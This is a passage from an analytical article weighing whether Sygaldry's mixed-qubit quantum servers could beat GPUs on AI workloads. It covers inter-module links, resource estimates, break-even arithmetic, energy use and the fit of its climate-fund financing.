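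Quantinuum's *Optical Engineer*, a job advertisement, describes a plan to go from the 98 qubits of Helios to hundreds of thousands in a later system called Lumos. Control wiring is one reason scaling up is hard. IBM's Condor chip, with 1,121 superconducting qubits, needed about a mile of wiring inside its refrigerator, according to Mundada and colleagues. In most designs, the amount of wiring grows almost in proportion to the number of qubits. Many companies have therefore turned to smaller, linked modules, so even a machine with one type of qubit may need to send quantum states between them.

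### Moving a quantum state between types

Linking different types of qubit is harder than linking identical ones, especially if one type is superconducting. Superconducting qubits exchange energy with microwaves at 4 to 8 gigahertz, while atoms and ions emit light at hundreds of terahertz, so one photon of that light carries tens of thousands of times as much energy as one microwave photon. Microwaves also can't simply travel to the next module through a room-temperature cable, because the cable's heat produces many microwave photons that would drown out the signal.

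A device called a transducer converts photons between microwave and optical frequencies, usually with a strong laser that makes up the difference in energy. DARPA calls this conversion a "long-standing challenge". A transducer's quality depends on its efficiency, the fraction of photons it converts, and its added noise, the number of stray photons it mixes in with the signal. Raising efficiency while reducing noise is difficult because the laser heats the device, and heat creates stray microwave photons. A transducer that physicists in Colorado reported in 2022 reached an efficiency of 47 percent but added 3.2 noise photons, more than three times a single-photon signal. Other designs add much less noise but convert fewer photons.

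Sending the data itself through such a device would be reckless, since nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and a lost photon would take the data with it. Engineers instead plan to use teleportation, which relies on Bell pairs, pairs of entangled qubits with one half in each module:

1. Each module entangles one of its qubits with a photon and sends the photon to a detector between the modules. Certain detector signals show that the two qubits now form a Bell pair. If a photon gets lost, the modules try again, and no data is at risk.
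2. The sending module measures the data qubit together with its half of the Bell pair. This destroys the state there and produces two ordinary bits.
3. The receiving module uses the two bits to choose one of four corrections. Its half of the pair is then in the original state.

Loss in the link makes Bell pairs slower to produce, and noise makes them less accurate. Cohen says that transfers by teleportation are 1,000 times slower than operations inside a module and have 100 times lower fidelity (accuracy), and that links between different types of qubit are even worse. DARPA wants links that transfer 10 million states per second with 99.9 percent fidelity, which would match the best two-qubit gates. If Cohen's ratios apply to those targets, today's links would make about 10,000 transfers per second, and about 10 percent of them would have errors.

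Purification can reduce the errors by turning several poor Bell pairs into one good pair. In the simplest case, only one kind of error occurs and the operations inside each module are perfect. The modules compare two pairs, keep one if the comparison shows no error, and otherwise discard both. If each pair is correct with probability F, the surviving pair is correct with probability

F² / (F² + (1 − F)²).

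Starting from F = 0.9, one round raises the fidelity to 98.8 percent and a second raises it to 99.98 percent. Because each round uses up pairs and sometimes fails, producing one final pair takes about five original pairs. Real links have several kinds of error and imperfect operations, so they need more pairs. Purification can make up for a noisy link, but only by using a larger share of its limited output.

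Transferring a logical qubit takes many more Bell pairs than transferring a physical one. The fastest method that Mundada and colleagues consider teleports every data qubit, which takes 225 Bell pairs at code distance 15. A single link producing 10,000 pairs per second would need about 22 milliseconds to transfer one logical qubit, or more than 100 milliseconds with the purification described above. At DARPA's target rate and accuracy, it would need about 22 microseconds. Using many links in parallel would shorten these times, but each link requires its own hardware.

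Another method joins the two codes along one edge and moves the logical qubit across gradually. It needs only 15 links at distance 15 and also works between codes of different sizes, but the transfer takes many rounds of error checks, and the slower module determines how long each round lasts. If the transfer takes 15 memory rounds of 1 millisecond each, a superconducting processor runs 15,000 of its own rounds in that time.

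Software can hide some of this delay by fetching data early and working on something else while it waits. Mundada and colleagues' compiler, the program that schedules the operations, moves an idle qubit to memory only if

error from waiting in the processor > 2 · (error per transfer) + error in storage.

The factor of 2 accounts for moving the qubit into memory and back. Short waits don't justify these two transfers, so a poor link leaves more qubits in the processor and reduces the benefit of having a memory.

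DARPA is now paying researchers to work on these problems. It launched the HARQ program on 14 April 2026, by coincidence the same day Sygaldry announced its financing. DARPA's *For quantum computing, different qubits are better together* (2026) lists 15 participating organizations, including the University of Michigan, which has invested in Sygaldry, but not Sygaldry itself. A company may have many reasons not to take part, so Sygaldry's absence means little.

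DARPA admits in its call for proposals that there is "no basis" for reaching its link targets with standard methods and components. When a potential applicant objected that the targets were very hard for conversion between microwaves and light, the agency replied on the program's web page, *HARQ*, that they were "intentionally hard". The teams have 24 months to develop components, and DARPA leaves the first experimental test of a complete link to a possible later phase.

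Some combinations avoid microwaves. Atoms, ions and rare-earth crystals all work with light, and converting one color of light to another is generally easier than converting microwaves to light. If Sygaldry combines only these types, which would fit the emphasis on optics in its hiring, it will avoid the hardest conversion. But it will also give up the microsecond error-correction cycle of superconducting circuits, which matters a great deal for a company selling accelerated servers.

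A superconducting processor can also store data in a neighboring device on the same chip, such as a microwave resonator, rather than in a separate, distant memory module. *'This computer works almost like a guitar'* (Amir, 2026) describes a fingernail-sized chip from ETH Zurich that stores quantum data in vibrations.

### What mixed designs could save

Researchers usually test these designs on factoring (finding the prime factors of a large number) because many groups have estimated its requirements. The standard test case is a 2,048-bit number of the kind that protects internet traffic. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that a superconducting machine would need 20 million physical qubits with an error rate of 0.1 percent.

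In *Factoring 2048-bit RSA Integers in 177 Days with 13436 Qubits* (2021), Gouzien and Sangouard instead propose combining a small processor with a separate memory. The processor would have about 1,500 times fewer qubits than Gidney and Ekerå's machine, but the calculation would take about 530 times as long. The 13,436 qubits do not include the memory, which would have to hold quantum states in 28 million locations, with 45 time slots each, for up to two hours. This memory would need less control than the millions of individually controlled qubits it replaces, but it doesn't yet exist, and Gouzien and Sangouard acknowledge that building an efficient one is the remaining challenge.

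A separate memory helps with factoring because most of the data spends most of its time waiting. In the most efficient published version of the calculation, each qubit is idle for 96 to 97 percent of the steps, according to Mundada and colleagues. The researchers, who work at the quantum software company Q-CTRL, one of the participants in HARQ, made the most detailed study of a mixed machine so far. They planned the calculation down to individual operations, including the waiting and the transfers, on superconducting processors with a slower memory. Their results, next to the earlier estimates, are:

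| Design | Physical qubits | Time to factor |
|---|---|---|
| One type, superconducting (2019) | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Small processor and separate memory (2021) | 13,436, plus the memory | 177 days |
| Superconducting processors and slower memory (2026) | 381,000 | 9.2 days |
| The same with a special unit for addition | 439,000 | 4.9 days |
| The same without that unit, but with long-range connections in the memory | 190,000 | 9.2 days |

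The group also tested smaller calculations with 1,000 logical qubits. The mixed machine's processor held only three logical qubits at a time, and the rest stayed in memory. For a quantum Fourier transform, a common building block of quantum algorithms, a single-type machine needed 49 million physical qubits and failed 55 percent of the time. With an error-corrected atomic memory, the mixed machine needed about 354,000, which is the 138-fold reduction in the paper's title. It failed 1.3 percent of the time if a round of checks in the memory took 50 microseconds, and 6.1 percent of the time if a round took 1 millisecond, which is closer to current hardware. With the slower memory, the calculation took 3.6 times as long as on the single-type machine.

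The 138-fold figure depends heavily on the size of the baseline, a single-type machine that uses 49,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, although storing one takes only 449. Most of the rest are probably in magic-state factories, which prepare special states for operations that the surface code can't perform directly. In the study, each logical qubit in a processor has three factories, each with 72 logical qubits. If all 1,000 of the baseline's logical qubits count as part of the processor, their factories need about 48.6 million data qubits. The mixed machine has only three logical qubits in its processor, so it needs only nine factories.

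But a machine with one type of qubit could share factories too. Gidney and Ekerå's design has about 6,200 logical qubits and 20 million physical qubits, or about 3,200 physical qubits per logical qubit, including those in the factories. That is one-fifteenth of the number in Mundada and colleagues' baseline, even though Gidney and Ekerå assume twice the physical error rate.

Factoring gives a fairer comparison, since both sides have optimized their designs for it. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google lowered his estimate for a superconducting machine to fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. The mixed machine would use 381,000 qubits, which reduces the number by a factor of at most 2.6. It also takes longer and again assumes half the error rate, which accounts for part of the saving. A factor of two or three would still be valuable in a machine this expensive, but it is far below 138,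 and further below DARPA's goal of 1,000.

To run the quantum Fourier transform, Mundada and colleagues' mixed machine needs about 45,000 links between modules if its memory corrects errors, and ten times as many if it uses a simpler memory that stores data without correcting it. A mixed machine saves physical qubits, but it relies on large numbers of these links, which DARPA considers the component furthest from ready.

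None of these studies covers an AI calculation, but parts of them are relevant to Sygaldry's published method. A wavefunction flow alternates between quantum Fourier transforms and long stretches of arithmetic in which the circuit runs a neural network. Mundada and colleagues tested both a Fourier transform and addition, and the mixed machine made far fewer errors in each. In a large network, the machine would also have to store most intermediate results while the processor works on others, so a separate memory could plausibly help. A mixed machine would need fewer qubits and make fewer errors, but it would not save time. In the group's tests, it took 0.9 to 3.6 times as long as the single-type machine.

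### The case for a single type

Much of the benefit in these studies comes from separating memory from processing, which doesn't require different types of qubit. Gidney's 2025 design packs idle data more densely than active data on a single superconducting grid. In trapped-ion machines such as Helios, ions can wait in one area and move to another for calculation, so the data never has to change form. In their comparison of earlier designs, Mundada and colleagues themselves describe Helios as having a separate memory that the processor can access at will.

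Links between modules that use the same type of qubit also look more manageable. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) divides the calculation among modules that all use atoms. With 100,000 Bell pairs per second between modules, the calculation takes only about 10 percent longer than in one large module. That rate is a hundredth of DARPA's target for links between different types of qubit, but it is enough here because atomic processors are slow. This slowness remains a drawback for AI, but the link is no longer the main obstacle.

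Better codes are also reducing the number of qubits that single-type machines need. Mundada and colleagues cite a recent design that would factor the same number with about 100,000 qubits, and another that would need about 10,000. They object that the first assumes connections between distant qubits that many types of hardware lack, and that the second would take about 120 years. Both objections are reasonable, but ions and neutral atoms can already make distant connections by moving. A mixed machine has to beat these designs as they improve, rather than the 2019 estimate of 20 million qubits.

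The best argument on the other side is Cohen's. He predicts that by 2035, single-type machines with far more than 1,000 logical qubits will be prohibitively expensive to build if their qubits are fast but error-prone, or to run if their qubits are accurate but slow. Speed matters more for AI than for many scientific problems, because a chemist may accept waiting a month for an answer, while an AI company can buy more GPUs instead. If Sygaldry's algorithms need both many logical qubits and fast operation, a single type of qubit may not be able to provide both.

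While running Rigetti Computing, Chad Rigetti argued that superconducting technology had the best long-term prospects, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Chad Rigetti on why Superconducting and Rigetti is the Best Bet*. He has since changed his mind, which is understandable because no one yet knows which technology will win, as Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026) reports. But combining atoms and superconducting circuits in one server doesn't spread the risk of choosing the wrong technology, as investing in a company of each kind would, because the server works only if the atoms, the circuits and the link between them all work.

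## Comparing time, energy and cost with GPUs

A customer will buy a quantum-accelerated server only if it does some AI task faster, with less energy or for less money than GPUs. Sygaldry bases its case for such a server on a forecast that AI will need $5.2 trillion of investment and about 125 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2030. The company doesn't name its source, but both numbers appear in McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, which *Data center demands*, also from McKinsey, dates to 28 April 2025.

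McKinsey's 125 gigawatts is the data-center capacity for AI that companies would add between 2025 and 2030 in the middle of its three scenarios. It measures the power the new buildings could draw, not the output of new power stations. The low scenario has 78 gigawatts and $3.7 trillion of investment, and the high one has 205 gigawatts and $7.9 trillion.

About 60 percent of the $5.2 trillion pays for chips and other computing hardware. Another 25 percent goes to power generation, transmission, cooling and electrical equipment, and the rest to land and buildings. A machine that only saved electricity would not reduce hardware spending, the largest item. To do that, a quantum-accelerated server would have to cost less than the GPUs it replaced.

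Estimates of actual electricity use are lower. Physics Today's *How much electricity does a quantum computer need?* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency, which found that data centers of all kinds used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expects their consumption to more than double by 2030. With world consumption at roughly 28,000 terawatt-hours a year, 1.5 percent is about 420 terawatt-hours, or an average of 48 gigawatts. If McKinsey's 125 gigawatts ran continuously, they would add about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year. Part of the gap exists because data centers seldom draw their full capacity. Investment forecasts have risen. The research firm Omdia now expects more than $1.6 trillion for 2030, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Trillion-Dollar AIDC Boom Gets Real*.

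All of these figures show a need for cheaper and more efficient computing. But the forecast ends about when Sygaldry hopes to start commercial production, so its servers could only affect what companies build after that.

### When a quantum machine becomes faster

A machine that needs fewer steps, but slower ones, loses on small problems and wins on large ones. The break-even point is the problem size at which both machines finish together. Suppose a classical processor needs N steps, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup needs √N, and each quantum step takes R times as long as a classical one. The quantum computer is faster if

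R · √N < N, which means N > R².

If R is one million, the break-even point is 10¹² classical steps. At one nanosecond per classical step, both machines then take about 17 minutes.

An AI company can also divide the work among many GPUs. With M of them sharing it perfectly, the condition becomes

R · √N < N/M, which means N > (R · M)².

With 1,000 GPUs, the break-even point rises to 10¹⁸ steps, where the quantum computer and the GPUs each take about 12 days. This assumes that the work divides perfectly among the GPUs, which is fair for tasks such as generating many independent samples.

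Larger speedups change the result a great deal. The table uses the same assumptions, with R at one million and one nanosecond per classical step:

| Speedup | Quantum steps | Break-even with one GPU | Break-even with 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | √N | 10¹² steps, 17 minutes | 10¹⁸ steps, 12 days |
| Quartic | N^(1/4) | 10⁸ steps, 0.1 seconds | 10¹² steps, 1 second |
| Exponential | log₂ N | 2.5 × 10⁷ steps, 0.03 seconds | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ steps, 0.04 seconds |
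| Exponential, with a fifth power | (log₂ N)⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ steps, 3 days | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ steps, 9 days |

A plain exponential speedup reaches break-even almost at once. But many proofs of exponential speedup allow some power of the logarithm, as in the last row, and a fifth power is enough to move the break-even point close to that of a quadratic speedup or beyond it. The break-even point of an exponential speedup is therefore hard to estimate without knowing the power and the constant factors.

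*Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025), which describes a public tool for such comparisons, recommends comparing a quantum computer with classical processors of similar cost. The number of GPUs to count therefore depends on the price of Sygaldry's machine, which the company hasn't given. For scale, Welingelichte Kringen's *Quantumcomputer verbruikt minder dan 20 kilowatt en moet AI-datacenters zuiniger maken* (2026) reports that the Australian quantum computer maker Diraq bases its estimate of the benefits for drug research on a machine costing less than $100 million a year. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU per hour, $100 million pays for about 3,800 GPUs running all year.

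Buying more quantum computers speeds up a search less than buying more GPUs does. If 100 quantum computers each search a hundredth of the N possibilities, each needs √(N/100) steps, so the search takes a tenth of the time one would need. Using 100 GPUs instead of one would cut the time to a hundredth.

The same arithmetic applies to Sygaldry's published method, which needs about 1,380 preparations to find a one-in-a-million outcome. The quantum computer is faster than one GPU if a preparation takes less than about 725 times as long as a classical sample. To beat 1,000 GPUs, it would have to complete each preparation in less time than a classical sample takes, which is impossible because its circuit has to run the same neural network several times per time step.

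### What published estimates have found

Ryan Babbush and colleagues concluded in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) that quadratic speedups had poor prospects with the error correction of the time, even under assumptions that favored the quantum computer. Quartic speedups looked significantly better. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer added in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023) that a useful speedup needs a reasonably short break-even time as well as a manageable problem size. They recommended looking for speedups greater than quadratic on problems with little data to load and read out.

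Later work has mostly confirmed the verdict on quadratic speedups. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reviews studies of brute-force search and code-breaking that reached the same conclusion, and finds that ordinary mining chips are still faster and cheaper than quantum computers. Mining closely resembles rare-event sampling, since both generate candidates until one passes a test. *Recent quantum runtime (dis)advantages* (2025) re-examines two reported speedups on existing quantum machines and finds that neither holds when total running time is counted.

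Methods that go beyond a quadratic speedup now look more promising. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* examines sampling low-energy arrangements of many interacting magnetic spins. The usual quantum walk, which gives a quadratic speedup, would break even after about 1,000 years. In a new version, the quantum computer proposes the next arrangement as well as deciding whether to accept it. This gives roughly a sixth-degree speedup, meaning it takes about the sixth root of the classical number of steps, and would break even in less than a day.

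That estimate assumes that physical operations take 20 nanoseconds, and the sixth-degree speedup is extrapolated from simulations of at most ten spins. The estimate also compares the quantum computer with only one specialized classical chip, but adding chips matters much less when the speedup is this large. By the same reasoning as above, using 1,000 chips would make the break-even time about four times as long, compared with 1,000 times as long for a quadratic speedup.

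The estimates are even more favorable for one optimization problem. *Regularized Warm-Started Quantum Approximate Optimization and Conditions for Surpassing Classical Solvers* (2026) concerns Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. It estimates a break-even time of under 0.2 seconds for networks of 3,000 points, using a machine with fewer than 1.3 million physical qubits. The comparison is stronger than most because it includes classical methods of any kind. But a classical solver takes the same time at that size, so the practical value depends on how quickly the quantum machine's advantage grows with larger networks. Neither spin sampling nor Max-Cut is a major part of training or running AI models.

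The most detailed estimate for AI training appeared in November. In *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026), all affiliated with the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, calculated the break-even point for the method of Liu and colleagues. That method turns gradient descent into one huge linear system and is meant to give an exponential speedup. Wolf and colleagues assumed that the quantum computer has a gate time of 10 nanoseconds, which is very fast for an error-corrected machine, and that the classical computer performs only a billion operations a second, far fewer than a GPU. They also assumed that just 100 weights in the result are nonzero, however large the model.

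| What the comparison includes | Model size at break-even | Running time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the linear system once | About 1,000 weights | About 10⁹ seconds (32 years) |
| The same, with loading and readout | About 10⁶ weights | About 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
| Full training, against ordinary gradient descent | About 10²¹ weights | More than 10²⁰ seconds (3 trillion years) |

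In the first two rows, the classical machine solves the same linearized equations as the quantum computer. This favors the quantum computer, because nobody would train a model that way on a classical machine. In the last row, the classical machine trains in the normal way.

Readout accounts for most of the quantum method's disadvantage. By the paper's formulas, recovering 100 weights to within 1 percent takes ten billion runs, and at the size in the table's last row, each run lasts about 570 years. If a tenth of the weights are nonzero, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the quantum method never breaks even.

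Preparing the equations also limits the speedup. A classical computer must calculate the gradient, the slope of the error for every weight, which takes time proportional to the size of the model. Ordinary training calculates a gradient at every step, while the quantum method needs one for every 100 steps, so even an infinitely fast quantum computer would make this stage of training at most about 100 times faster. That would be very valuable, but it isn't an exponential speedup.

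Wolf and colleagues estimated the running time of an older quantum solver because no full estimate exists for the newer, better one that Liu and colleagues had in mind. If constant factors are ignored, the newer solver would be about 400,000 times faster with these settings, which would cut the running time from 3 trillion years to roughly 7.5 million.

They also suggest that parallel computing could shorten the break-even times drastically. Parallel GPUs alone would not do so, because the quantum running time hardly depends on the size of the model. Faster classical hardware would only raise the break-even size. With a single GPU a million times faster than the assumed processor, that size would rise from 10²¹ weights to about 10²⁷. The quantum part would have to run in parallel too, and Wolf and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated this for linear solvers.

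### Running a language model once on a quantum computer

A rough calculation shows how large R can be for AI. Take a language model with 8 billion weights and suppose that a quantum circuit evaluates it once, to produce one token. A quantum computer might do this as part of a larger algorithm that handles many inputs in superposition. The assumptions are:

- one multiplication per weight, so 8 × 10⁹ multiplications
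- 100 error-corrected gates per multiplication
- one microsecond per gate, with one gate at a time

That makes 8 × 10¹¹ gates and 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) gives 10⁹ to 10¹² quantum operations as the hoped-for range for broad practical advantage, so a single token would take 80% of the upper limit.

One microsecond is optimistic. In the spin-sampling estimate above, one layer of error-corrected operations takes 280 nanoseconds multiplied by the code distance, even with the fastest hardware considered. At distance 25 a layer takes 7 microseconds, which increases the total time from nine days to 65.

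A GPU with enough memory can produce a token from such a model in about 4 milliseconds, the time it needs to read 16 gigabytes of weights at 4 terabytes a second. The quantum evaluation takes 200 million times as long. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer would break even with one GPU on a task that requires 4 × 10¹⁶ GPU evaluations, which would take either machine about 5 million years.

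Running gates in parallel would shorten the calculation, because most multiplications within a layer of the model don't depend on each other. The total number of gates would stay the same. Finishing in one second would require doing 800,000 multiplications at a time. If each needs about 32 logical qubits for its two inputs and its result, the machine would need nearly 26 million logical qubits. At 449 physical qubits each, the figure from the distance-15 example in the previous section, that is more than 11 billion physical qubits. The machine would also need enough factories to supply special states for all the gates.

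Smaller networks are more realistic for Sygaldry's sampling method, but the comparison still favors the GPU. Suppose a wavefunction flow has 200 time steps and runs a network with one million weights eight times per step. With the same gate assumptions, one preparation takes 44 hours, and finding a one-in-a-million outcome takes seven years. Using 10,000 multipliers at once would cut the seven-year search to six hours but require about 320,000 logical qubits. An ordinary sampler would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications to generate a million samples, and a GPU doing 10¹⁴ useful multiplications per second would finish in about two seconds.

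These are illustrations rather than forecasts. A better circuit might need far fewer gates per multiplication, and a model designed for quantum hardware might need fewer multiplications. But even a hundredfold improvement would not close the gap.

### From time to energy

According to TNW, Sygaldry's thesis is that cost and energy limit AI more than raw computing power. A slower machine could still be worth having if it used less electricity. The energy for a task is power multiplied by running time, so the quantum machine saves energy only if

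P(quantum) · T(quantum) < P(classical) · T(classical).

The power has to include cooling and control equipment, which usually draws far more than the qubits. These are some published figures, together with one for a common AI rack:

| System | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral-atom computer, a few hundred qubits | Under 10 kW | Existing machines |
| Silicon computer from Diraq, 8 qubits | Under 20 kW | Existing machine |
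| Superconducting cloud system | About 25 kW | Existing machines |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs, introduced in 2024 | About 120 kW | Existing machine |
| Silicon computer, 1 million physical qubits | Well under 1 MW | Projection |
| Six designs with 4,000 logical qubits each | Under 1 MW to over 100 MW | Projections |
| Superconducting computer, 20 million physical qubits | About 110 MW | Projection |

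The figures for existing neutral-atom and superconducting machines come from Glätzle's *How can we scale quantum computing in the most energy-efficient way?* (2026). He heads a company that makes neutral-atom computers, so he has an interest in the comparison. The six projections are rough estimates by the engineer Olivier Ezratty. Physics Today quotes him as saying that most manufacturers don't share their power consumption openly. *Estimating The Energy Consumption of Quantum Computing from A Full System Aspect* (2026) reports that quantum cloud services also seldom disclose how much energy cooling and control add.

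The last row is calculated from an estimate by Edward Parker of the think tank RAND that breaking a 2,048-bit encryption key with 20 million qubits would use 890 megawatt-hours of electricity, costing $64,000 at 2023 prices. If this takes eight hours, as in Gidney and Ekerå's design, the average power draw would be about 110 megawatts, slightly more than Kim's figure for the largest AI training runs.

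Better control electronics could bring such numbers down. Cooling accounts for about 80 percent of the power used by today's superconducting machines, according to Physics Today, but control may use more than cooling in machines with thousands or millions of qubits. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2026) uses an optimistic 5 milliwatts per physical qubit for control chips inside the refrigerator at 4 degrees above absolute zero. For a million qubits, that is up to 5 kilowatts of heat. A large refrigerator needs roughly 250 watts of electricity to remove one watt of heat at that temperature, so cooling the control chips alone could take more than a megawatt. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026), the source of the figure for a million silicon qubits, reaches a lower total with cold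 electronics that let many qubits share instruments.

A quantum computer also draws about the same power whether it is working or idle, because most of that power keeps the machine cold and its support electronics on, according to *Energetics of Rydberg-atom Quantum Computing* (2026). A slow calculation therefore uses a lot of energy, even if each gate needs little. In a quantum-accelerated server, GPUs waiting for the quantum part would add their own idle power.

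For the 8-billion-weight model, running the quantum machine for nine days at only 25 kilowatts would use 5.6 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $400 at Parker's electricity price. A GPU with its share of the rack draws about 1.7 kilowatts, so it uses about 7 joules in 4 milliseconds. The quantum machine would use three billion times as much energy, and a real fault-tolerant machine would probably draw far more than 25 kilowatts.

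Energy does have one advantage over time as a goal, because parallel GPUs don't move the break-even point. A thousand GPUs finish in a thousandth of the time but draw a thousand times the power. For a quadratic speedup, the quantum machine saves energy if

N > (R · P(quantum) / P(classical))²,

where P(classical) is the power of a single GPU. With R at one million again, a 25-kilowatt quantum machine would start saving energy at about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, long before the 10¹⁸ steps at which it would outrun 1,000 GPUs. It would take about four hours over a task that the GPUs finish in less than four minutes. A one-megawatt machine breaks even on energy at 3.5 × 10¹⁷ steps and a 100-megawatt machine at 3.5 × 10²¹. The energy advantage comes first whenever the quantum machine draws less power than the whole group of GPUs it competes with.

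*Unveiling Energetic Advantage in Superconducting Cat-Qubits Quantum Computation* (2026) compares a quantum Fourier transform with its classical counterpart and also finds that the quantum version saves energy at smaller problem sizes than it saves time, even with realistic cooling and control. According to the study of silicon qubits, the energy saving comes first because a quantum gate's disadvantage against a classical operation is much smaller in energy than in time.

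This is good support for the idea that the first advantage of quantum computers may be lower energy use. It is weaker support for any AI application, because the classical transform outputs the whole list of results, while the quantum one leaves them in amplitudes that a user can't simply read out. In *How quantum technologies could rebalance the sustainability equation*, McKinsey likewise expects quantum computers to reduce the energy used in certain calculations, and possibly the energy used per AI task. Glätzle, who is generally optimistic, calls it an open question whether quantum computers will significantly speed up the training of the most advanced models.

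### Quantum computers in ordinary data centers

Sygaldry wants its servers to work alongside classical equipment in data centers, where a few companies already have quantum computers. S&P Global lists superconducting machines from Oxford Quantum Circuits in Britain and Japan, and a photonic processor from Quandela in France.

The newest installation is Diraq's machine, which went into an Equinix data center in Sydney this fall. Its qubits are the spins of single electrons in silicon, while the earlier installations used other kinds of qubit. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Could Solve AI Energy Drain, Says Tech Founder* (2026), based on an AFP interview, calls this the world's first field test of a small silicon-based quantum computer in a commercial data center.

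Diraq's quantum computer in a Sydney data centre draws just under 20 kilowatts, including cooling and control, compared with 5 to 15 kilowatts for a standard server rack (Information Age, *Sydney data centre gets world-first quantum computer*, 2026). Dense AI racks draw more than twice as much as Diraq's machine. The companies are testing how it exchanges data with the surrounding computers, how it affects network traffic and how well it works with the other equipment.

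A sealed quantum computer that fits next to ordinary servers removes one practical doubt about Sygaldry's plan. But the test can't show that quantum hardware saves energy on AI, because eight qubits have only 256 amplitudes, which any laptop can simulate. Diraq's founder, Andrew Dzurak, expects such machines to take over a good part of AI's calculations within five years. His forecast depends on Diraq's plans for 150,000 qubits in 2029 and 2 million in 2031. The larger system is supposed to run on "a few hundred kilowatts". At 300 kilowatts, it would use 0.15 watts per qubit, about 17,000 times less than today. Even 2 million qubits would make only 1,600 to 4,500 logical qubits at the code distances used earlier.

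Sygaldry's mixed design may be harder to install because a server that combines different types of quantum hardware would have to meet the requirements of each in one place. S&P Global notes that quantum computers have no standard construction and that their building requirements vary by type. Superconducting machines need protection from vibration, stray radio waves and magnetic fields, while the lasers for atoms and ions have to stay precisely aligned.

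### A falling price to beat

GPUs will keep improving until 2030, and the models that run on them are also getting cheaper. According to McKinsey, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in February 2025 that its V3 model had cut training costs about 18-fold and inference costs about 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Progress may well slow, but a speedup that looks large against today's prices could be worthless by the time a quantum server is ready.

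A quantum accelerator would share some of this progress. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. A quantum server running the small model would also need fewer multiplications, and so fewer gates. Using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would simplify each quantum multiplication too. The classical chips in Sygaldry's servers would improve along with those in other servers.

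Other savings would be available only to the GPUs, and the quantum part would have to offer larger ones. These include faster and cheaper chips, software that serves many users at once so that each weight read from memory is used in more calculations, and sparse activation, which runs only the parts of a model needed for a given token. A quantum circuit working on many inputs in superposition would generally have to include every part that any of those inputs might need, so it could skip much less.

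If, for illustration, improvements of this kind made GPUs three times faster each year while quantum hardware stayed the same, R would be 81 times as large after four years. The break-even point would be about 6,600 times higher for a quadratic speedup, but only about 100 times higher for the plain exponential speedup in the first table. Faster quantum gates would lower both break-even points, so the outcome depends on whether GPUs or quantum hardware improves more.

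A better method may help GPUs more even when quantum computers can use it too. If it cuts the number of classical steps to a tenth, a GPU finishes in a tenth of the time, but a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup still needs about a third of its original time. A quantum computer with an exponential speedup gains almost nothing, because its running time barely depends on the size of the problem.

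Total demand for computing is growing four- to fivefold a year, faster than chips are improving, according to Deloitte. This gives Sygaldry a larger market but doesn't necessarily help its machines reach the break-even point, which depends on the size of a single task. McKinsey expects inference to be the largest AI workload by 2030, and much of inference consists of separate, fairly short requests. A data center could answer a billion of them a day without running a single calculation large enough for the quantum computer to outperform GPUs.

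## Whether the money and the timetable fit the task

Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which led Sygaldry's Series A, invests in technologies that could cut greenhouse gas emissions. A quantum computing company is an unusual choice for such a fund. Latitude Media's *Can quantum computing help solve the load growth problem* reported that some observers wondered whether the deal stretched the definition of climate technology. Carmichael Roberts, the fund's managing partner, bases his case for the investment on AI's electricity use. In the press release that The Quantum Insider carried, he said the AI industry "needs a breakthrough in performance per watt". He told Garfinkle that the energy intensity of large language models was growing at an unsustainable rate, and that there was a way to break this pattern that Sygaldry could use.

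AI's total electricity use is growing fast, but if "energy intensity" means the energy used for one answer of a given quality, it is probably falling, since the cost of such answers has fallen steeply. Roberts's argument works better as a claim about total demand. Techstrong's *All Aboard the Quantum Train* (2026), an industry report, calls the energy argument for quantum computing in AI "the right commercial question" but "not yet a commercial answer".

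### Why a climate fund would take the risk

Breakthrough Energy, the organization behind the fund, said in 2023 that it backs only startups with "a conceivable pathway" to cutting emissions by 500 megatons a year, about 1 percent of the world total. The fund turns down companies with a small effect on emissions even if their technology is certain to work. It also expects to wait longer for returns than most venture investors, who hope to be repaid within a decade.

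This is a demanding test for an AI server. The new AI data centers in McKinsey's forecast would use at most about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that electricity would emit about 500 megatons of carbon dioxide at 0.45 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, roughly today's world average. To pass the test by saving AI electricity alone, Sygaldry's servers would have to eliminate nearly all of that consumption, unless AI grew far beyond the forecast. Companies might also do more computing if it became cheaper, which would cancel part of the saving.

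Other climate investors give broader reasons for backing quantum computers. Mark Cupta of Prelude Ventures, which has invested in the field since 2018, told Latitude Media that all the world's computers together could not solve some problems in a useful amount of time, so solving them on a quantum computer saves an "effectively incalculable" amount of energy. But nobody runs those calculations today, so solving them would not reduce any data center's electricity bill. Morgan Sheil of the World Fund, a European investor, pointed to indirect benefits such as better batteries. Her fund backed the quantum computer maker IQM in 2022 partly for that reason. Sygaldry's machine might eventually be useful for chemistry too, which would give its investors another way to earn a return, but the company is designing it for AI.

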